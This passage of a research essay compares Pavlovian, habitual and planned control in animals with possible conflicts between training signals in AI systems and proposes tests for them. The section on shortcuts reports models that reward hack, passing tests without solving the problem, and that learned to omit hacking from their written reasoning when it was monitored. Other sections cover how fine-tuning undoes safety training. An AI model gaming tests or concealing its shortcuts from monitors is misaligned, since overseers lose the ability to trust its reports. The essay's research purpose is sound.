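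The simpler measures, counts of mistaken withdrawals and comparisons of reaction times, showed no significant change in the bias, perhaps because they could not distinguish a Pavlovian withdrawal from a deliberate attempt to explore. The evidence for a change therefore depends on comparing models. Adding a general tendency to touch the jellyfish improved the models' fit more than letting the fear weight change did.

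Control only increased during the session, so practice or growing familiarity with the shocks could also have reduced the bias. Mahajan and colleagues recommend adding jellyfish that start controllable and become uncontrollable. If the bias rose again for those jellyfish, practice could not explain the rise.

### Uncertainty or lack of control?

Dorfman and Gershman's weight depends on whether knowing the action improves the prediction. Mahajan and colleagues' weight depends on how far recent outcomes differed from what the person expected, whether or not another action would have changed them. The table compares the two rules for someone who has tried both actions and now knows the odds, with a shock counting as 1.

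| Situation | Average error | Weight based on control | Weight based on recent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock half the time, whatever the person does | 0.5 | High | High |
| Shock every time, whatever the person does | 0 | High | Low |
| Correct action avoids shock 80% of the time | 0.32 | Low | Intermediate |
| Correct action always avoids shock | 0 | Low | Low |

The published experiments mostly compare the first situation with the third. When two of the jellyfish became controllable, their outcomes also became more predictable, as did those of Hartley's robots and Dorfman and Gershman's decoys. Either rule can therefore explain the weaker bias in the controllable condition. An inescapable but fully predictable shock would distinguish the two rules, because only the rule based on control predicts a strong Pavlovian bias in that case.

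Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Ligneul and colleagues (2022) suggesting that controllability, not predictability, determines which system dominates. Hartley's experiment also supports this. People who started with control showed little increase in their Pavlovian weight after losing it, although outcomes had become harder to predict. A weight based only on recent errors should have risen. But Hartley estimated these weights using Dorfman and Gershman's model, so the result is not an independent comparison of the rules.

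Mahajan and colleagues defend their measure because it is easy to compute in a large environment such as a grid. They also argue that Dorfman and Gershman's weight can fluctuate considerably even when the true amount of control stays the same. The two teams also studied different responses, one to rewards and the other to pain, and the brain may not regulate both in the same way.

### Pavlovian responses that serve or distort a plan

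Under both rules, Pavlovian control is mainly a default for situations that a person cannot control or does not yet understand. In *Goal-directed recruitment of Pavlovian biases through selective visual attention*, Algermissen and den Ouden argue that this does not explain why the biases remain strong in familiar situations. They propose that people can use Pavlovian responses to help carry out a plan. Someone who intends to press might look at the possible reward, which encourages pressing, while someone who intends to withhold might look at the possible punishment.

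Two experiments tracked the eye movements of 35 and 64 people, respectively. Participants' plans to press or withhold affected when and for how long they looked at information about rewards and punishments. What they looked at then biased their responses in the expected direction. People whose plans had a stronger effect on their attention also performed better, although this correlation does not show that attention caused the improvement. If people use attention to recruit Pavlovian biases that support their plans, a strong Pavlovian influence need not mean that instrumental control has failed.

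Pavlovian responses may also affect which plans a person considers. Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai trees in your head*, proposed that people have a Pavlovian tendency to prune their plans by no longer examining a sequence of choices when it leads to a large loss. Suppose one route loses 100 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20. The first is better by 20 points, but a person who stops examining it at the loss never discovers the later gain.

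The simulated agent in the T-shaped maze missed a larger reward beyond a painful stretch because it visited that side too rarely to learn what was there. A person who prunes can miss such a gain despite knowing the whole map, and so may choose badly even though the planning system controls the choice. The two arbitration rules weight one controller against another, which does not describe this kind of influence.

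### Stronger bias in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often feel driven to repeat an action they know is unnecessary. Pang and colleagues tested whether Pavlovian responses contribute to this urge, in addition to habits or weak goal-directed control. They compared 36 people with the disorder and 37 healthy volunteers on the two-button version of the go/no-go task.

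The patients had a stronger Pavlovian bias (π) than the volunteers. The estimated difference was 0.56, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 1.04, so its size is very uncertain. The patients also learned more slowly from feedback. They took longer than the volunteers to learn to win by not pressing, but no longer to learn to avoid a loss by pressing. Pang and colleagues did not find a stronger learning bias in the patients.

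In both groups, theta waves over the middle of the frontal cortex became stronger when the Pavlovian response conflicted with the correct choice. In the volunteers, this increase came 400 to 650 milliseconds after the picture appeared, before their average response at 679 milliseconds. In the patients it lasted from 424 to 800 milliseconds and overlapped with their average response at 700 milliseconds. Pang and colleagues suggest that the patients detected the conflict, but that the resulting control signal came too late to guide the response reliably.

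The patients were taking psychiatric medication and the volunteers were not, so medication might account for some of these differences. Because the task did not test for habits by devaluing an outcome, the results suggest another possible cause of compulsive behavior but do not rule out habits.

Mahajan and colleagues suggest another way Pavlovian control could contribute to illness, particularly anxiety and chronic pain. Someone who avoids moving after an injury may never discover that movement has become safe. The person might always have had a strong Pavlovian bias, or might have an ordinary bias that fails to weaken when the danger becomes more predictable. Pang and colleagues' behavioral model could not distinguish these possibilities, because it gave each person a constant bias. Experimenters could distinguish them with a task in which threats become predictable partway through, by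 comparing how quickly patients and healthy people stop withdrawing.

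## 2018 to 2026: do AI systems trained on several signals show such conflicts?

Developers train many AI systems on more than one kind of feedback. A chatbot, for example, first learns to continue text and later learns to give answers that people prefer. The animal experiments suggest three requirements for showing that such a system has a conflict like the pigeon's. It must have at least two learned tendencies that an experimenter can change or remove separately, these must favor different acts in the same situation, and some identifiable factor must shift the balance between them. Habits and goal-directed actions in rats meet all three requirements: brain damage can remove either one, devaluation makes them favor different acts, and longer training favors habit. A mistake by an AI system is not enough evidence of conflict, because a system with a single controller also makes mistakes.

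Engineers can build an AI system with separate controllers, which makes its tendencies separate by design. Most language models are single networks that developers train in stages, and it is an open question whether what a model learns in each stage stays separate.

### Agents built with separate controllers

In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents a Pavlovian system, a cached-value system and a planner. Four agents searched a walled grid of 24 by 36 squares for a hidden radio transmitter. Openings in the walls, called gates, led toward a clearer signal. In some other areas, the agents lost GPS and could no longer determine their exact positions. An attempt succeeded when the agents together located the transmitter to within half a meter.

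Each agent chose its moves with a softmax rule based on this score:

score = Q + βg

Q is a weighted average of the planned and cached values of the move. The term g is positive for a move into a gate, negative for a move into an area without GPS, and 0 for most other moves. Its size is that of V, the Pavlovian value of the agent's current square. The programmers set which cues attract and which repel, as evolution did for the pigeon. Because g ignores the sign of V, an agent that had come to expect losses would still be drawn to a gate. β stays fixed, unlike the weight in Mahajan and colleagues' simulated fear system.

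The weights given to planning and cached values depend on how often each has predicted well. If *n* of a system's *N* predictions were nearly correct, its reliability is *n*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − *n*). A planner that was nearly correct 90 times out of 100 has a reliability of 909, and a cached system that was nearly correct 60 times has 151.5. The planner then gets 909 / (909 + 151.5), or 86 percent, of the weight.

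Across 40 simulation runs, agents with all three systems settled on an efficient routine after about 200 attempts, sooner than agents that lacked the planner or the Pavlovian system. In the final routes that Shan and colleagues compared, agents without the Pavlovian system also found the transmitter, but passed along the edge of an area without GPS. Agents with the Pavlovian system ended up relying less on planning. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the cues, which kept the agents out of places where rewards were hard to predict and so made their cached values more reliable. A Pavlovian influence can therefore shift the balance between the other two controllers without directly favoring either.

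In the simulation, the cues never conflicted with the reward. An agent earned 8 points for entering a gate and lost 8 for entering an area without GPS, and its instrumental systems also learned from these points. All three systems therefore tended to favor the same moves.

An omission schedule, in which entering a certain gate canceled every reward, would create a conflict. The score would then match the 2006 pigeon equation apart from its scale, with β equal to ω / (1 − ω). Shan and colleagues set β to 1, which corresponds to an ω of 0.5. At that setting, an agent with little randomness in its choices would rarely enter the gate. With β at 2, or an ω of 2/3, it would enter on half of its attempts and lose the reward each time it did.

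The agents also had something like a bodily need. A low battery or a long search reduced the reward for every step. The reduction was the same whichever cue was present, so unlike the need for sodium in rats, it could not have made one repulsive cue attractive.

Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, note that engineers have usually left Pavlovian learning out of such systems or merged it with instrumental learning. Researchers can use systems like theirs to test what a rule for combining controllers would do, but not to find out whether conflicts arise in systems that were not designed to have them.

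### Several signals, one set of parameters

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual measure of error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error over an enormous amount of text.

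Developers then usually train the model in the same way on a much smaller set of example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. With task reward, a program checks the result, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests.

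These signals usually change the same parameters. Shan and colleagues reserved separate parts of their agents for different signals, but this procedure does not reserve one part of the network for likely text and another for rewarded answers.

Learning to predict text closely resembles one model of how animals form habits. A language model gives each possible next word a score, which the softmax rule turns into a probability. To reduce the prediction error, training changes each score in proportion to *c* − *p*, where *p* is the word's current probability and *c* is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's rule for habits without reward has the same form, except that the animal learns from its own acts and the language model learns from other people's writing. Pavlovian responses depend on a prediction of reward or harm, which text prediction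 does not involve. If likely text interferes with rewarded answers, the closest parallel in animals is therefore this kind of habit rather than a Pavlovian response such as the pigeon's peck.

### How far a reward moves the default

In preference training, developers often penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. Training then aims for the highest average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the navigation agents.) The best possible result is:

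π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Here π_ref(a) is the probability that the reference model gives answer *a*, r(a) is the reward for that answer, and π(a) is its probability after training. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(a) gives the formula.

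Suppose the reference model gives its default answer with probability 0.9, and the other answer earns a reward of 1 while the default earns 0. With β at 1, the rewarded answer has a weight of 0.1 × e = 0.27 before rescaling, and the default has 0.9. After rescaling, the rewarded answer's probability is 0.27 / 1.17, or about 0.23. A weaker penalty would raise it further.

| Strength of penalty β | Rewarded answer earns 1, default earns 0 | Rewarded answer earns 2, default earns 1 | Rewarded answer earns 2, default earns 0 |
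|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.46 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

In this formula, as in the pigeon equation, a default competes with a learned preference. But the default's advantage is a constant, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2, which the reference model fixed before reward training began. The pigeon's pull to peck grows with the food it has been getting. Adding the same reward to both answers would therefore leave the model's choices unchanged, while extra food on every trial would make the pigeon peck more. Doubling the reward for the correct answer makes the model more likely to choose it over the default. But in the pigeon equation with ω at 0.8, doubling the grain reduces the share of trials on which the bird withholds its peck from 38 to 34 percent.

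Giving the default answer is not a mistake under this training objective. With β at 1, always giving the rewarded answer would score −1.3, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 2.3. Staying with the reference model would score 0.1, with no penalty. Giving the rewarded answer 23 percent of the time scores highest, at 0.16. The penalty in effect rewards the model for staying close to its default, whereas the pigeon gets no reward for pecking. The trained model also has only one set of probabilities, so behavior that looks like a compromise between two controllers can come from a single policy.

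Even without a penalty, earlier training limits what a model can learn from reward. The model can learn from the reward for an answer only if it sometimes gives that answer. If the reference model gives it once in a million attempts, the model will probably never give it, and so never be rewarded for it, in a run of a few thousand attempts.

### Likely words in exact tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues compared language models to humans, who get back pain and love fatty food because they evolved under different conditions from those they live in now. They argued that models have similar quirks because developers train them to predict internet text and then use them for other tasks. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text,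 even in tasks with only one right answer.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that confirmed this sensitivity to probability. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words, even though the cipher worked the same way in both cases. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2024 that o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, did much better than earlier models but was still sensitive to probability.

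This is a good candidate for a conflict, because the correct decoding has one word where ordinary text would have another, and the probability of the correct answer affects which one the model produces. But a single inference process could produce the same errors. A person reading smudged handwriting also relies on which words are likely. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favors the correct word over a rival by 20 to 1. If the correct word is 5 times rarer than the rival in such sentences, the combined evidence still favors it by 4 to 1. If it is 100 times rarer, the combined evidence favors the rival by 5 to 1. The model then gets the answer wrong because it decodes poorly and uses sensible background knowledge to compensate.

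To separate the explanations, an experimenter could ask the model to decode the message letter by letter and then copy out the result. Once the model had written every letter correctly, there would be no uncertainty left for background knowledge to resolve. If it still replaced an unlikely word with a likely one while copying, it would be behaving much more like the Brelands' raccoon, which had learned to pick up the coin but had trouble letting it go.

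### A return to earlier behavior

Ji and colleagues studied whether models tend to go back to what they learned in pretraining. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models on example answers and saved three successive versions of each. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the error was lower when the later version was trained on the earlier one's answers, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. Ji and colleagues call this "resistance". But the two directions used different answers, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

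A second experiment provides clearer evidence. Ji and colleagues trained two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety fell steeply at first and then leveled off. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The researchers call this effect "rebound", and it was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

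They explain both effects by the amounts of data involved. In their theory, a model compresses all its training data together, and further training disturbs its fit to each data set in inverse proportion to the set's size. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the set of safe answers, further training should disturb the fit to the safe answers roughly a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual training examples. The 2024 experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

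Rebound differs from instinctive drift in two ways, though they may look alike. The Brelands kept rewarding their pigs for carrying coins, while Ji and colleagues trained their models to do the opposite of what they had learned. The models also changed during further training, not at the moment of choice. A closer match to drift would be a model that became less safe while developers continued to reward safe answers. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety. This is closer to drift because nobody taught the model to be unsafe, but the new material did not reward safe answers either.

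The better parallel is with extinction and with Bouton's habits, where later learning suppresses earlier learning without erasing it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* considers whether later training undoes or only masks the tendencies that models acquire from task reward, and argues that it has not completely undone them. A conflict requires that the earlier tendency survive and that it influence choices while the later one is still in force.

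### Shortcuts and bad advice

Models trained on task reward sometimes learn to reward hack, which means finding shortcuts such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people look for signs of this. Google analyzed a run in which training also acted directly on the written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

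If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The fall in hacking-related words therefore greatly exaggerates any improvement. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

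The model could earn reward for its solutions and still avoid the pressure on its reasoning by taking a shortcut and leaving out the words that would reveal it. A purely instrumental learner would do the same. The pigeons that moved their pecks to a harmless key also avoided the penalty, but they were still pecking for no reward. The shortcuts in Google's run had probably earned reward, so they are not evidence of a second controller.

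A different Google experiment did force a choice. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test using Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 67.4 percent of the tasks, but only 36.0 percent when the user's request included plausible but wrong advice about how to proceed. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

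Of the results on recent models, this one comes closest to the standard. Preference training could teach a model to go along with users' suggestions, while task reward teaches it to complete the task. The bad advice would then put these two tendencies in conflict, and the warning would strengthen the second relative to the first. But the model may instead have believed the advice. In that case it would resemble a planner with a mistaken understanding of its task, like the people who misunderstood the two-step task, and a warning would help by making it check that understanding.

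An experimenter could rule this out by first asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether each piece of advice would work. The important cases are those where the model correctly says the advice would fail but follows it during the task. Comparing the model before and after preference training would show whether that training is responsible.

### A planner trained without planning

Even a clear conflict in behavior would not prove that a network contains separate controllers. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from each step to the next, on a version of the two-step task. They used a model-free learning rule based on reward prediction errors. At each step the network received its last action and reward as input, and the rewards changed repeatedly during training.

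The researchers then froze the network's parameters, so the model-free rule could no longer change them. The network still adapted to new rewards through changes in its activity. After a win that followed a rare transition, it tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would, even though it had been trained with a model-free rule.

The type of training therefore doesn't determine the type of control, and a pattern of behavior doesn't reveal how many controllers produced it. A language model that sometimes follows a user's bad advice and sometimes ignores it might have two competing tendencies, or it might have learned one complicated policy that responds to details of the request. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* makes a similar point about OpenAI's o3. Some people who looked at the model's reasoning after reward training thought it was simply seeking reward within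 each task, but the paper's preferred conclusion is "we can't tell what it is".

Despite Wang's result, a single network may have separable parts. A rat's brain is also one connected network, and researchers found its controllers by damaging it. Similar experiments are easier in a language model, because experimenters can switch off chosen parameters and restore them afterward. Boyi Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing about 3 percent of a model's parameters could make it unsafe with little effect on its general abilities.

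That is a single dissociation, and safety may just be more fragile than other abilities. Evidence for two controllers would require a double dissociation. Switching off one set of parameters should stop the model from substituting likely text for the correct answer on an exact task, without affecting its ability to follow the rule. Switching off another set should impair rule-following but leave the preference for likely text intact.

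It would also help to know which training signal produced each tendency. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. But tracing two tendencies to different signals would not prove that they remain separate in the finished model. Tendencies produced by the same signal can also be separate, as a rat's habits and goal-directed actions can be even when the same food pellets produced both.

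### An omission test for a language model

An omission test needs a response that occurs without any history of reward. An experimenter could add invented phrases to a model's pretraining text, so that one made-up word is almost always followed by another. Because the words are new, the model could not have earned preference or task rewards for completing the phrase. Force-feeding the newly hatched chicks served the same purpose, since it ensured that they had never earned food by pecking.

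The experimenter would then give the model a task reward for continuing the phrase with anything except the usual word. The experimenter would have to leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because that penalty encourages the model to keep its default. After enough training, an ordinary reward learner should almost never give the usual word.

Training the model only on the task would make the test unfair in one respect, because a pigeon on an omission schedule still sees the light followed by food whenever it doesn't peck, which renews its prediction of food. The experimenter could copy this by continuing to train the model on text that contains the phrase, but that text would teach the same response that the task reward discourages.

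In a simple case, the model chooses between the usual word, with probability *p*, and one other word. Let λ (lambda) be the weight on text prediction relative to task reward. Text prediction pushes the score of the usual word up by λ(1 − *p*), and task reward pushes it down by *p*(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = λ. With λ at 0.3, the model would keep producing the usual word 30 percent of the time, however long training lasted. This can happen without a second controller, because the two signals train a single policy to do incompatible things.

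A better design would let the model distinguish the two situations. The phrase would appear in ordinary documents during text prediction and after a clear instruction during the rewarded task, so a single policy could learn to complete it in documents but not in the task. If the model still produced the usual word in the task after long training, and did so more often when the experimenter added more documents with the phrase, text prediction would be interfering with a response that the model could have learned.

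This would still resemble a habit more than Pavlovian control. To test for a Pavlovian influence, the experimenter could use one cue to signal that both answers will earn a large bonus and another to signal that neither will. The difference in reward between the answers would be the same either way. Under the reference-policy formula, the cues should have no effect if the reference model responds to both in the same way. A Pavlovian influence should make the usual word more common after the bonus cue, just as a prediction of food makes a pigeon more likely to peck.

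### Devaluing what a tool produces

Outcome devaluation could show whether a language model uses a tool because of what the tool produces. An agent could call one program that returns silver tokens and another that returns gold tokens, and exchange both for points. The experiment would follow the same steps as with rats.

| Step with rats | Step with a language model |
|---|---|
| Train the rat to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water | Train the model to call one program for silver and another for gold |
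| Pair pellets with illness while the lever is absent | Teach the model that silver is now worthless, without mentioning the programs |
| Check that the rat refuses pellets | Offer silver and gold directly and check that the model takes gold |
| Test the rat with the food dispenser off | Freeze the parameters and test without showing results |
| Devalue sugar water in other rats | Devalue gold in a copy of the same model |

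A model that turned down silver but kept calling the silver program would meet the usual definition of a habit. The experimenter could save copies of the model after different amounts of reward training and test whether this behavior became more common with practice. The comparison would be cleaner than in animals, because two groups of rats always differ in more than their training.

Devaluing the tokens is harder. Guidi and colleagues point out that an artificial agent's internal state does not change unless its designers model one, so an experimenter cannot satiate a language model with silver. If the experimenter states during the test that silver is worthless, a model might avoid the silver program because preference training has taught it to respond to such messages. If the model instead learns through separate training that silver is worthless, it must combine that fact with one it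 learned at a different time, that the program returns silver. A failure to combine them would look like a habit. Asking about each fact separately would show whether the model knew both, and questions that require it to combine similar pairs of facts would show whether it can do so.

The experimenter could also vary how much reasoning the model writes before it chooses. People under time pressure respond more habitually than people who have longer to prepare. If a model called the silver program when it had to answer at once, but switched to gold when it could reason first, the amount of reasoning would be what shifts the balance. The experimenter should judge this by the model's choices, not its explanations, because the model in Google's training run learned to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning.
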